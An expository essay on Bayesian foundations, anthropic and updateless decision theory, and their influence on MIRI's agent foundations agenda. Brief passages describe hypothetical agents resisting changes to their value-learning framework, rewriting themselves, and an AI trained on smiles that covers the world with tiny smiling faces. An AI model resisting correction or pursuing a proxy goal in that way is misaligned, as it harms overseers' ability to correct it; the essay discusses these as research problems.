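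Few people work on this. Kosoy leads a small group called CORAL. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, raised nothing, though other funders, including a British government agency, have supported the research. The 2020 posts now carry a warning that their notation is obsolete and refer newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the bounds on regret to a wider range of problems, including simple environments whose state changes as the agent acts. It is still not known whether any fast method can achieve those bounds.

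## Using probabilities to decide when an agent has copies or predictors

De Finetti and Savage inferred beliefs from choices but, unlike the infra-Bayesians, kept beliefs separate from desires. To infer a person's credence from a choice, both had to assume something about how much that person values the prizes. This assumption causes little trouble for ordinary bets, but it matters a great deal when an agent may have copies or deals with someone who can predict its actions.

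### What choices reveal

Suppose a farmer is equally willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains this summer. It looks as if the farmer's credence in rain is 0.5. But a dollar may be worth more to the farmer in a drought. Perhaps the farmer's credence in rain is really 0.8, and each dollar is worth 0.625 units of value after rain and 2.5 units after a drought. Expected utility depends only on credence multiplied by value:

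| | Rain | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.5, equal values | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Credence 0.8, unequal values | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

The products are the same, so both descriptions predict the same choice in every bet on the weather. Savage's axioms allow the unequal values. They require a person to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and this farmer prefers more money to less in any weather. Savage's theorem gives a unique set of credences only under the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Under that convention, the farmer's credence is 0.5.

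### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to wide attention in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this but can't tell one waking from another. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

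"Halfers" say 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experimenters repeat this many times, a third of her wakings will follow heads.

Now let someone offer her a $1 ticket on tails for a price x at every waking. She loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails, so her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

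which makes the fair price 2/3. If she can buy only one ticket per experiment, her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and the fair price is 1/2.

A thirder would expect the price of 2/3, but a halfer can pay it too. She gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts it double, because she will buy two tickets if the coin lands tails. As with the farmer, multiplying probability by value gives the same results under both descriptions, up to a constant factor.

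### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a paper first posted in 2011, uses this to avoid the question of what Beauty should believe. In anthropic decision theory, she works out which rule she would have wanted all her wakings to follow, using the coin's ordinary probability of one half, and follows that rule. The price she should pay then depends on her values:

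- If she will give all the money to a cause, only the total matters, and the price is 2/3.
- If she regards her wakings as separate people and cares about their average gain, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, so the price is 1/2.
- If the average also includes other people, the price rises with their number. It is 0.57 with one other person and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 in a large population.

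Even selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms, and offer each person a ticket that pays 1 after tails. Someone who cares only about their own body counts the loss after heads only if they are the person created, which has probability 1/4. They count the gain after tails with probability 1/2, so they would pay up to 2/3 for the ticket. Someone who identifies with whoever exists after heads counts the loss with probability 1/2, so they would pay up to 1/2.

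Armstrong argues that the usual justifications of probability don't settle Beauty's credence. A well-calibrated person is right about half of the claims she gives a credence of 1/2, but that half could be counted across wakings or across experiments. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments allow different priors. Some philosophers have used bets to argue for 1/3, but Armstrong replies that these philosophers are making an assumption about how much Beauty, at one waking, cares about herself at the others.

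Beauty's decisions also depend on her decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory also considers what the act indicates about things it doesn't cause, such as what Beauty does at her other waking. Armstrong notes that a halfer who uses evidential decision theory generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who uses causal decision theory. An observer therefore can't infer her credence or her decision theory from her behaviour alone.

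Armstrong's theory relies on the coin's probability of one half, but it doesn't need a second probability when Beauty wakes. His conclusion that probability is the wrong tool for such problems therefore goes too far.

Defenders of a correct credence can also accept all these prices but deny that the prices measure belief. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) gives a good example of why. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist and assumes that her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her payment from nothing to $100. She therefore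 presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After heads, Beauty plays this game. After tails, she also wakes three times, but gets $100 for each press of Left. Her credence in heads should clearly be 0.99, and with that credence she still presses Right, for an average of $99. If she got the numbers backwards and gave heads a credence of 0.01, she would press Left and average $201, about twice as much, even though that credence is wrong.

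Conitzer also proves that this can't happen to a thirder in additive games, where the total payment is the sum of the payments for each waking. A thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her expected payment in such games, and a halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this result necessarily settles the matter, and it shouldn't, because adding up the payments is only one of the ways of valuing wakings that Armstrong distinguishes. Jaynes's requirement that equal states of knowledge get equal probabilities doesn't settle it either. Beauty could apply it to three indistinguishable wakings and get 1/3, or to two sides of a coin and get 1/2. This is the same difficulty as with the cube and the die.

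### Probability as a measure of caring

If choices only reveal a product, one can ask whether the probabilities in it have to be beliefs at all. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers four things the weights might mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. But nobody has any information about what made that world real, so it is unclear what the weights should be before any observations.
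- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are a person's beliefs about which one they are in. Someone who has observed nothing has no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal. (With infinitely many worlds, this is de Finetti's lottery over the whole numbers.)
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. This seems just as arbitrary, and nobody has any information about what distributes the reality.
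- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much a person cares about each. These weights are arbitrary too, but people may be allowed arbitrary values.

Wei Dai's main complaint was that a prior is meant to describe total ignorance, but any definite prior contains information. For example, one could infer from a universal prior which reference machine its author used. Evolution may have put useful information into people's genes, but if evolution works roughly like Bayesian learning, one can ask what prior it started with. Wei Dai leaned towards interpreting probabilities as degrees of caring, because arbitrariness is least troubling under that interpretation, but noted that it gives people another hard problem about their values.

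A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about worlds that follow simple laws, when they could care only about worlds in which everything turns out well for them. The reply was that people don't in fact have such values. Someone who saw a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real, and still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, apparently already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter also recalled that wishing had never worked before. But a world in which wishes start to work tomorrow fits that experience equally well, so the experience is a reason to expect wishing to fail only for someone who already gives such worlds little weight.

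The reply is reasonable as a description of people, but a new machine has no values until someone gives it some. On this interpretation, choosing the machine's prior is a task for moral philosophy, like choosing its utility function.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Wei Dai thought the caring interpretation fitted well with updateless decision theory, a proposal from earlier that year. The theory addresses a weakness of causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* illustrates this weakness with two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A causal decision theorist who thinks the other program will cooperate with probability p values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p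 + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But identical programs must make the same choice, so they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Wei Dai and Yudkowsky independently concluded that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs.

In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent has a list of programs that might describe its world. When it receives an input, it considers how all of these programs would run for each output its code could give to that input, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. The agent never explicitly conditions on its observations. It ignores a world that they rule out only if its choice makes no difference there.

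In ordinary cases, the results match those of conditioning. Suppose the agent must predict draws from an urn with five red and five white balls, and receives a logarithmic score. Its best policy is to announce the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 4/9 after one red draw, as Bayes's theorem implies.

This version chose an output for one input at a time, which can leave copies uncoordinated. If two copies receive the labels 1 and 2 and win a prize only by giving different answers, they also need to agree on which copy gives which answer. Wei Dai's 2010 revision chooses a whole policy, a mapping f from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its expected utility as

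EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the ways all the listed programs might run, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best f before it receives any input and follows it from then on.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case in which this policy differs from what a conditioning agent would do. Omega, the predictor from the two-question bet, is known to be honest and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega will never return. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

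−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After tails, an agent that conditions gives heads a credence of 0 and sees only a loss of $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

The best argument for paying is that anyone who had heard of the game in advance would have wanted to bind themselves to pay. A machine that can rewrite its own program could bind itself this way. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, calls such self-modification inherently risky and says it is important for AI safety to find a decision theory that gives a machine no reason to modify itself this way.

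The argument depends heavily on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent that conditions on meeting Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent must still count the worlds where it met No-mega instead.

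### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would pay the $100 if it were even.

With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails", but the digit has only one possible value. Nesov suggests that Omega could find the part of the program that works out whether the digit is odd and replace its result. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if an odd digit were even, because it depends on how Omega alters the program. There is an answer to what the agent would do if Omega only simulated telling it that the digit is even, but that is a different question, because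 the agent might check the digit.

Suppose Omega has some acceptable method. For an agent with a credence of p that the digit is even, a policy of paying is worth

$10,000 × (1 − p) − $100 × p

which is positive as long as p is below about 0.99. An agent that hasn't computed the digit has a p of 0.5 and should plan to pay. Once it has computed the digit, p is 1 and it should refuse. A coherent prior doesn't help, because it would have had a p of 1 from the start. The agent therefore has to use the credences of some earlier time, when it or its makers still had logical uncertainty about the digit, and the theory doesn't determine which time.

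*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that an agent can't easily avoid this. Suppose an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will face Omega, and the program will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI decides only whether the program should pay, which is equivalent to betting $100 against $10,000 that the digit is odd. If the AI takes bets on digits of pi at all, it should write a program that pays. To be consistent with that choice, the program has to pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

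At a MIRI workshop in 2013, researchers considered giving the agent a "logical prior" from its less powerful creators. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, such an agent should pay Omega, but should compute the digit if someone offers it a simple bet.

This makes the agent's decisions depend on what its creators happened not to know. A designer who had looked up the digit would build an agent that refuses to pay, and one who hadn't would build an agent that pays, though both agents might know the same mathematics by the time Omega arrives. Jaynes's rules don't specify which of its past states of information an agent should use. Logical induction, which came later, doesn't provide a safe choice either. An agent could use a logical inductor's prices from some early day, but the logical induction criterion allows the prices on any particular day to be nonsense.

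### Why the prior resembles a set of values

If an agent conditions on evidence, the evidence usually outweighs its prior eventually, but an updateless agent keeps using its prior to weigh outcomes. Suppose two updateless agents know that the coin landed tails and agree about every other fact, but one started with a credence of 0.5 in tails and the other with 0.995. The first pays Omega and the second refuses, and no further evidence will lead them to make the same choice.

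The weight of 0.5 that the first agent still gives to heads can't be a belief about how the coin landed, because the agent already knows. The weight determines how much the agent will give up in the actual world for a gain in a world that it knows isn't actual. That makes it a kind of preference, which fits Wei Dai's caring interpretation very well. It also makes Jaynes's position harder to maintain, because two people with the same information can have different values without either making a mistake. But the prior reflects uncertainty as well as values. The weight was originally 0.5 because nobody knew how the coin would land, and someone who gave heads 0.005 only because they cared little about that world would also make terrible bets before the toss.

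### Demski's open-minded variant

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) objects to keeping the prior forever. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent that paid the first time will always pay, since its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. Demski expects that many people who would pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

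A broad prior causes a worse problem. Suppose an agent gives a weight of one half each to Earth and Lizard World, whose inhabitants pay $5,000 to anyone whose policy is to update normally. Paying Omega on Earth adds half of $4,950 to the agent's expected gain, while refusing adds half of $5,000 from Lizard World. The agent therefore refuses, even after it has seen that it lives on Earth.

A commenter pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian can also believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, and suggested that a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower a Bayesian's credence in such a god, while for an updateless agent only the prior weight matters. Another commenter thought that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

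An example from the discussion, which appears under the post's later title *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, shows the same problem in an agent that is supposed to learn what is valuable. The agent gives equal weight to two worlds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 in one, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 in the other. If each world's values apply only to that world, the best policy is to find out which world it is and make what is valuable there, for an expected value of 95. But if each set of values also applies to what happens in the other world, making rainbows in both is worth ½ × 200, or 100, while making what is valuable in each is still worth 95. The agent then makes rainbows even after learning that it is in the world where puppies are valuable.

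Demski proposes a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the credences it had, or would have had, after the observations up to an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. For example, if Omega kept using the same coin toss, an agent that uses credences a year out of date would pay Omega for about a year and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying.

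One objection is that such an agent would want to bind its later self to keep paying, and updateless decision theory was meant to remove this inconsistency. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves, and that an updateless agent with a broad prior probably would rewrite itself.

Another approach treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. If it pays twice, it ends with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, and the product is 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero because nothing is left after tails, so the agent should pay twice. Demski calls this analysis hand-wavy, but it shows how an agent could make limited sacrifices for other worlds.

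Another suggestion is that an agent keep its prior for physical facts but learn about logic. It would then pay when the outcome depends on a coin flip, but eventually stop paying when the outcome depends on a digit of pi.

More fundamentally, Demski considers which prior an agent should be updateless with. Suppose designers have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and using the wrong one would be catastrophic. They would want a machine to find out which is right and switch to it, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse, and calls the correct prior "subjectively objective", Yudkowsky's phrase. An earlier formulation of open-minded updatelessness, recalled in a comment, lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how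 to choose priors. The agent could then adopt an objective prior if it concluded that one exists, but neither version provides a way to tell whether one does.

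## Judging how far these views shaped the research questions

The evidence supports giving Jaynes and de Finetti some credit for the direction of the early research, but less than a simple version of the history gives them. In that version, the early researchers learn from Jaynes that each state of information has one correct probability, so they look for one ideal prior and one ideal reasoner. They get stuck on the mathematics, and make progress again only when they turn to de Finetti's test and require only that nobody can exploit the reasoner.

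### What the records can show

Yudkowsky's recollection of how Jaynes changed his approach to AI covers only one person and relies on memory. Reading lists and study groups show that people had encountered an idea, and a citation shows that authors knew a work by the time they finished writing, but none of these shows that the idea led anyone to a research question. The assumptions built into a research problem are better evidence because they show what people took for granted, although the same assumption can come from several sources. Dates can rule out an influence if a researcher posed the question before encountering the idea, but they can't prove one.

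The 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein cites Solomonoff, Hutter, Gödel and much work on decision theory, but not Jaynes, Cox, de Finetti, Ramsey or Savage. Jaynes may still have influenced them, since people seldom cite the textbook they learned from, but the case for his influence has to rest on the problems they chose.

### The problems in the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein list six topics. The table gives an example of each and a judgement about which view of probability would lead someone to study it.

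| Topic | Example of a problem | View that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | What is the right simplicity prior for a reasoner that is part of its world? | Objective |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do? | Neither |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a reasoner treat claims it can't yet prove? | Both |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | Neither |
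| Error tolerance | How can an agent allow for flaws in its own design? | Neither |
| Value specification | How can a machine learn what its operators want? | Neither |

The first topic best fits the idea that these views shaped the research questions. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to learn about "the ideal priors" for agents inside their universe, which is Jaynes's kind of question. De Finetti would have asked whose opinions the machine was supposed to have. But the same topic includes a problem that has nothing to do with priors. Suppose people want a machine to make diamond, which they define by the arrangement of its atoms. If the machine comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to work out which parts of that model correspond to the atoms its makers meant.

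In decision theory, early agent foundations researchers wanted a procedure that always identifies the best available action. This goal assumes that there is one right answer, but it takes the agent's preferences as given, so a follower of de Finetti could share it. Such a procedure is hard to specify because it is unclear what else would change if the agent chose differently. If an agent cooperates, its exact copy does too. It is less clear what to assume about a program that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

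Logical uncertainty is a problem for anyone who requires coherence, whichever view of priors they hold. To address it, Soares and Fallenstein asked for "a satisfactory set of priors" and admitted that nobody knew which properties were desirable or even possible. Their goal was more modest than the search for the best possible prior at MIRI's workshop a year earlier.

Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict what something smarter than a human will do. An agent that builds a smarter successor can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it would like to argue that the successor reasons as it does and that this reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument in formal logic, because a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

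Under error tolerance, Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that reason as if they were "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways", and so let people correct them. Both the objective and subjective views of probability hinder this more than they help, since a reasoner that only updates by conditioning can't come to doubt its own prior. Soares and Fallenstein noted a similar problem with agents that are uncertain about values. Such an agent can learn what people want, but has a reason to resist changes to the framework it uses for learning, even if that framework is flawed.

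The best evidence of Jaynes's influence may be in the work on value specification. Soares and Fallenstein include a problem about inferring the operators' preferences from a model of the operators, but not their priors. One would expect this from people who thought that values differ between people but beliefs have a right answer.

They also used probability theory to explain why people must do some research before delegating to machines. People who understand ideal Bayesian inference could ask a highly intelligent system for better and better approximations to it. Without that theory, they could only ask for help with "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", which is far vaguer. This argument relies only on the rules for combining credences and for conditioning, which Jaynes and de Finetti agreed on.

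### Other explanations for the agenda

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had experts assess some of MIRI's work in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares (2016) explained MIRI's choices in a reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. He described the aim as a generalisation of ideal Bayesian reasoning that can handle predictions about computer programs, and said the researchers were "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards".

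Solomonoff's influence is the most serious alternative to the explanation based on Jaynes. Solomonoff's theory grew out of Carnap's work, and Hutter called the resulting prior essentially unique, so someone who had never read Jaynes could have looked for the right prior for an agent inside its world. Either influence would lead to the same research problem, so we can't tell them apart from the agenda alone. Solomonoff himself came to defend the subjectivity of his method, so Jaynes may have added to researchers' confidence that a right prior exists.

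Researchers' use of mathematical logic explains why they studied Vingean reflection, and why they studied logical uncertainty through sentences of arithmetic. Soares wrote that logic happened to be mathematicians' main tool for handling claims like "this program outputs 7", and that MIRI would gladly use better tools.

The researchers' skills also influenced which questions they studied. One of the three papers, by Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, was about a program that checks proofs about its own successors. If one assumes that n + 1 infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist, one can prove that a system assuming only n of them is sound. A program can therefore approve a chain of successors of any chosen finite length, each assuming one fewer set than the last. An outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project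 immediately, and Kumar was already a major contributor to the proof software the project used.

Another reason for gaps in the agenda was a deliberate division of labour, so some of them are not evidence about anyone's philosophy. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out because an active community was already studying it. When a reviewer recommended research on particular learning algorithms, Soares agreed that it was valuable but said that machine learning researchers were better placed to do it.

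Finally, MIRI's researchers aimed to understand a system before building it. Soares said that they mostly imagined designing a safe system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looked for the obstacles that would remain, rather than working backwards from imagined disasters. Anyone who works this way will give little attention to how much computing power a method needs, whatever they think about priors. Soares added that if probability theory had not existed, MIRI would have been trying to develop it too.

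Without Jaynes's influence, researchers would probably still have listed all the problems about reflection, copies, correction and diamonds. They might have been less confident in searching for one best prior, but Hutter's work alone could have started that search.

### Whether de Finetti's test changed the direction

The dates contradict the second half of the story, because MIRI's researchers changed their question at least a year before they used bets to answer it. In December 2013 they were still looking for the best possible prior. In 2015 Garrabrant asked instead how well a program does on endless sequences of harder and harder questions. The betting test came in September 2016. Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem and a series of disappointing priors explain the change better.

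Soares's account of the last step, logical induction, also starts from a mathematical problem. He thought neither of MIRI's two methods for logical uncertainty was very interesting alone, and said logical induction came from attempts to combine them.

De Finetti's Dutch book argument had been part of the defence of the Bayesian ideal all along, so no one had to discover it before researchers turned a weaker version into a definition of good reasoning in 2016. In 2007, Omohundro used a similar argument to predict how machines would behave. In the discussion of Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Yudkowsky said that to change his mind about Bayesian reasoning, someone would have to refute Dutch book arguments, Cox's theorem and two other theorems, and offer an alternative that stood up to the same scrutiny.

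Garrabrant and colleagues compare their criterion to the arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti, though they may not have found it through those arguments. They cite Jaynes for the view that Bayes's rule is a fairly satisfying account of empirical uncertainty, but de Finetti accepted that rule too, so the citation doesn't mark them as objective Bayesians. They also cite a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who were studying prediction markets, for the idea of reading credences as market prices. They still required a good reasoner to do at least as well as Solomonoff's prior, given enough time.

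### Researchers who started elsewhere

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had once believed that everything in statistics should have a Bayesian explanation. His essay defends frequentist methods, above all online learning. Suppose N people bet on a series of horse races, and each loses between 0 and 1 per race. A learner who sees their bets before each race can divide a stake among them, giving each person a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is that person's total loss so far and η is a constant. The learner's regret is its own total loss minus that of the best person. With a suitable η, the regret after T races is at most

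√(T × ln N / 2)

For a billion people and 10,000 races, the bound is about 322, or 0.03 per race. It holds for any sequence of winners, even one an adversary picks.

The learner doesn't need a true hypothesis, only one that does well. If the loss is logarithmic and η is 1, Bayesian conditioning produces the same weights. So the two approaches share some mathematics but lead people to look for different guarantees. A Bayesian typically proves that a method does well on average under the prior, while Steinhardt wanted a limit on how far it could fall behind the best available advice.

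Yudkowsky answered that Bayesian theory explains why good methods work and was never meant as a toolbox. Steinhardt had described the problem of finding the few nonzero numbers among many from a limited set of measurements. If 20 out of 1,000 are nonzero, there are about 10⁴¹ ways to place them, too many for a Bayesian to consider one by one. A standard method that penalises the sum of the numbers' absolute values almost always finds the exact answer if there are enough random measurements. Yudkowsky saw this method as just an efficient way to find an answer that Bayesian theory also rates highly. He wrote that rules of reasoning lose their credibility only if they give wrong answers "even in the limit of unbounded computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge".

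That standard doesn't cover how much computation the reasoning takes or where the prior comes from, the two things a designer most needs help with. But any coherent reasoner with a well-calibrated prior meets it, so it doesn't favour Jaynes over de Finetti, and Yudkowsky was defending what they had in common.

He also had a strong objection to relying on past performance. An AI trained to produce smiles might make people happy while that is the best way to get smiles, then cover the world with tiny smiling faces once it has the technology. Its record of good results would give no warning. Steinhardt suggested letting the AI ask its programmers questions for a small penalty, but admitted this was only a sketch. He added that nobody can handle such cases without making assumptions, and that "thinking like a Bayesian" makes the choice of assumptions look mostly solved because one has assigned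 a prior. This seems to be the best criticism in the exchange, and it applies equally to objective and subjective priors.

Glenn Shafer, the inventor of belief functions, and the mathematician Vladimir Vovk started from bets. In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, a gambler with limited capital bets at a forecaster's prices, and the forecaster fails if the gambler can become infinitely rich without ever risking bankruptcy. If the forecaster prices every toss of a coin as if heads had a probability of one half, but 60% of the tosses land heads, a gambler who starts with $1 and always stakes a fifth of their money on heads will have over $550 million after a thousand tosses. In 2005 Shafer, Vovk and Akimichi Takemura showed that a forecaster who knows the gambler's betting rule can always find a price at which the gambler cannot profit, whatever the outcome, provided the rule is continuous.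 The market maker in logical induction sets prices in essentially the same way.

People with no stake in the dispute about priors therefore had much of the technique a decade before MIRI's researchers used it. MIRI's contribution was to apply such a test to uncertainty about mathematics. The comparison is limited because these groups also had different aims. Machine learning researchers need methods that run, and would pay attention to how much computation a method takes even if they had all learned probability from Jaynes.

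### What the outside reviewers found missing

Open Philanthropy published nine reviews, three for each paper. The reviewers mostly liked the technical work in the paper on proof checking but doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems. They were more critical of the two papers about logical uncertainty.

One reviewer of the paper on inductive coherence pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps, n = 10 already requires about 10³⁰⁸ steps. The reviewer also suspected that no program could tell how far the current estimate was from its final value, and saw no obvious way for users to put in their own prior beliefs. Soares replied that existing ideals of induction can't be computed at all, so an algorithm that can be computed, even in doubly exponential time, was progress. This is a fair answer for a theory of what is possible,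 but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide by a deadline.

One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers made that point about safety. A system that misses some patterns may be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty well, while one with excellent guarantees in the limit may be dangerously overconfident with any realistic resources. The adviser preferred research on faults in algorithms already in use. For example, Q-learning, a standard way of training agents, takes the highest of several estimated values, so it tends to overestimate. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5. A later version, double Q-learning, removes this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another.

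The remaining paper was about forecasting when answers arrive after longer and longer delays. An outside reviewer listed earlier work on delayed feedback, some of which the paper had missed, and asked why MIRI had not simply used exponential weights, the method from the horse races. Soares answered that the method fails on an example in the paper. In a simplified version, outcomes come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One coin toss determines a whole block, and the learner sees no outcomes until the block ends. The first of three forecasters always says 1, the second always says 0 and the third always says 1/2. The penalty is the squared error, so the best forecast is always 1/2, with an average penalty of 0.25 per question. But after a block of a thousand 1s, the first forecaster has a total penalty of at most 111 and the third has about 278. The learner therefore puts nearly all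 its weight on the first and says 1 for the next 10,000 questions. Half the time it is wrong about all of them, so its average penalty is 0.5 per question.

Soares was right about this example, but the reviewer had a more general complaint, that it was "intriguing if not self-defeating" to use infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power on a question that arises only because computing power is limited. But with a short list, somebody has to choose the forecasters, and even the best may be very bad at predicting hard computations.

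Another adviser's review may be the most useful for judging what the early researchers neglected. A small family of models may not include the truth, and the resulting errors are hard to reason about. A much larger family seems to remove that problem, leaving only uncertainty about which model is right and the difficulty of computing the answer, which logical uncertainty is a way to handle. But the adviser doubted that even a very large family would contain the truth. MIRI seemed to be trying very hard to find the right family, while the adviser would have assumed that people will get it wrong and looked for systems that can cope with the error, which the adviser expected to lead to a rather different research agenda.

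Jaynes in particular had little to do with researchers' neglect of how much computation reasoning requires, because de Finetti's theory also assumes logical omniscience. Solomonoff's influence better explains why they paid so little attention to false models and to where new hypotheses come from, since his method starts with every computable hypothesis and nobody has to invent one. Even so, Soares and Fallenstein did worry about flawed designs, under the name "error tolerance", and agent foundations researchers returned to false models with infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Online learning works better with false models, but someone still has to choose the forecasters.

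Of the gaps in the research questions, the neglect of differing priors is the one most likely to have come from an objective view of probability. People who start from de Finetti expect sensible people to have different priors, so they naturally ask which conclusions hold under all of them. Soares and Fallenstein discussed the danger of giving a few operators control of a very powerful system, and thought the system should act in other people's interest too. But they did not pose a comparable problem about whose beliefs it should start from, even though Walley's theory of sets of probabilities had been available since 1991.

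### Later assessments and the position in 2026

Yudkowsky used the term "executable philosophy" for philosophical work meant for designing AI, where an answer must be definite enough to turn into a program. A former MIRI researcher later judged the project a failure in *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*, mainly because MIRI had closed its agent foundations team and very few people were still working on the problems.

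That is evidence about an institution, and commenters disagreed about what else had failed. One thought that most of the philosophical premises were sound, but that researchers had underestimated how hard it is to get from them to useful conclusions without experiments, and had never managed to scale the ideal reasoner down to one that could run. Another objected that about ten people working for about ten years had done far better than anyone should have expected. A third said that Yudkowsky's main claim, that nobody can align AI without turning philosophy into programs, is still untested. The first explanation best fits the 2016 reviews, which criticised the theory's distance from any real reasoner much more than its view of probability.

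Others have judged the Bayesian ideal by what it led people to discover. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that looking for the Bayesian explanation of a method has not been very productive, and that statisticians generally find new techniques by looking for what works. A participant in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* declares "an absolute victory" for frequentists in machine learning. These are reasonable complaints about Bayesian statistics as a source of methods, but they apply less to agent foundations, whose researchers wanted to know what a good method should achieve. Logical induction is also a partial answer to them, because it is a Bayesian-looking theory that was found by weakening the Bayesian rules.

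The field has had no central institution since MIRI's team closed. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one person involved described AFFINE, a network set up on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, which had raised only small amounts of money. Most people were still applying for grants separately. The research of 2025 and 2026 has come from small groups such as Kosoy's and from Hutter and his co-authors. Much of it concerns the questions that reviewers found missing in 2016, such as false models and the amount of computation required.

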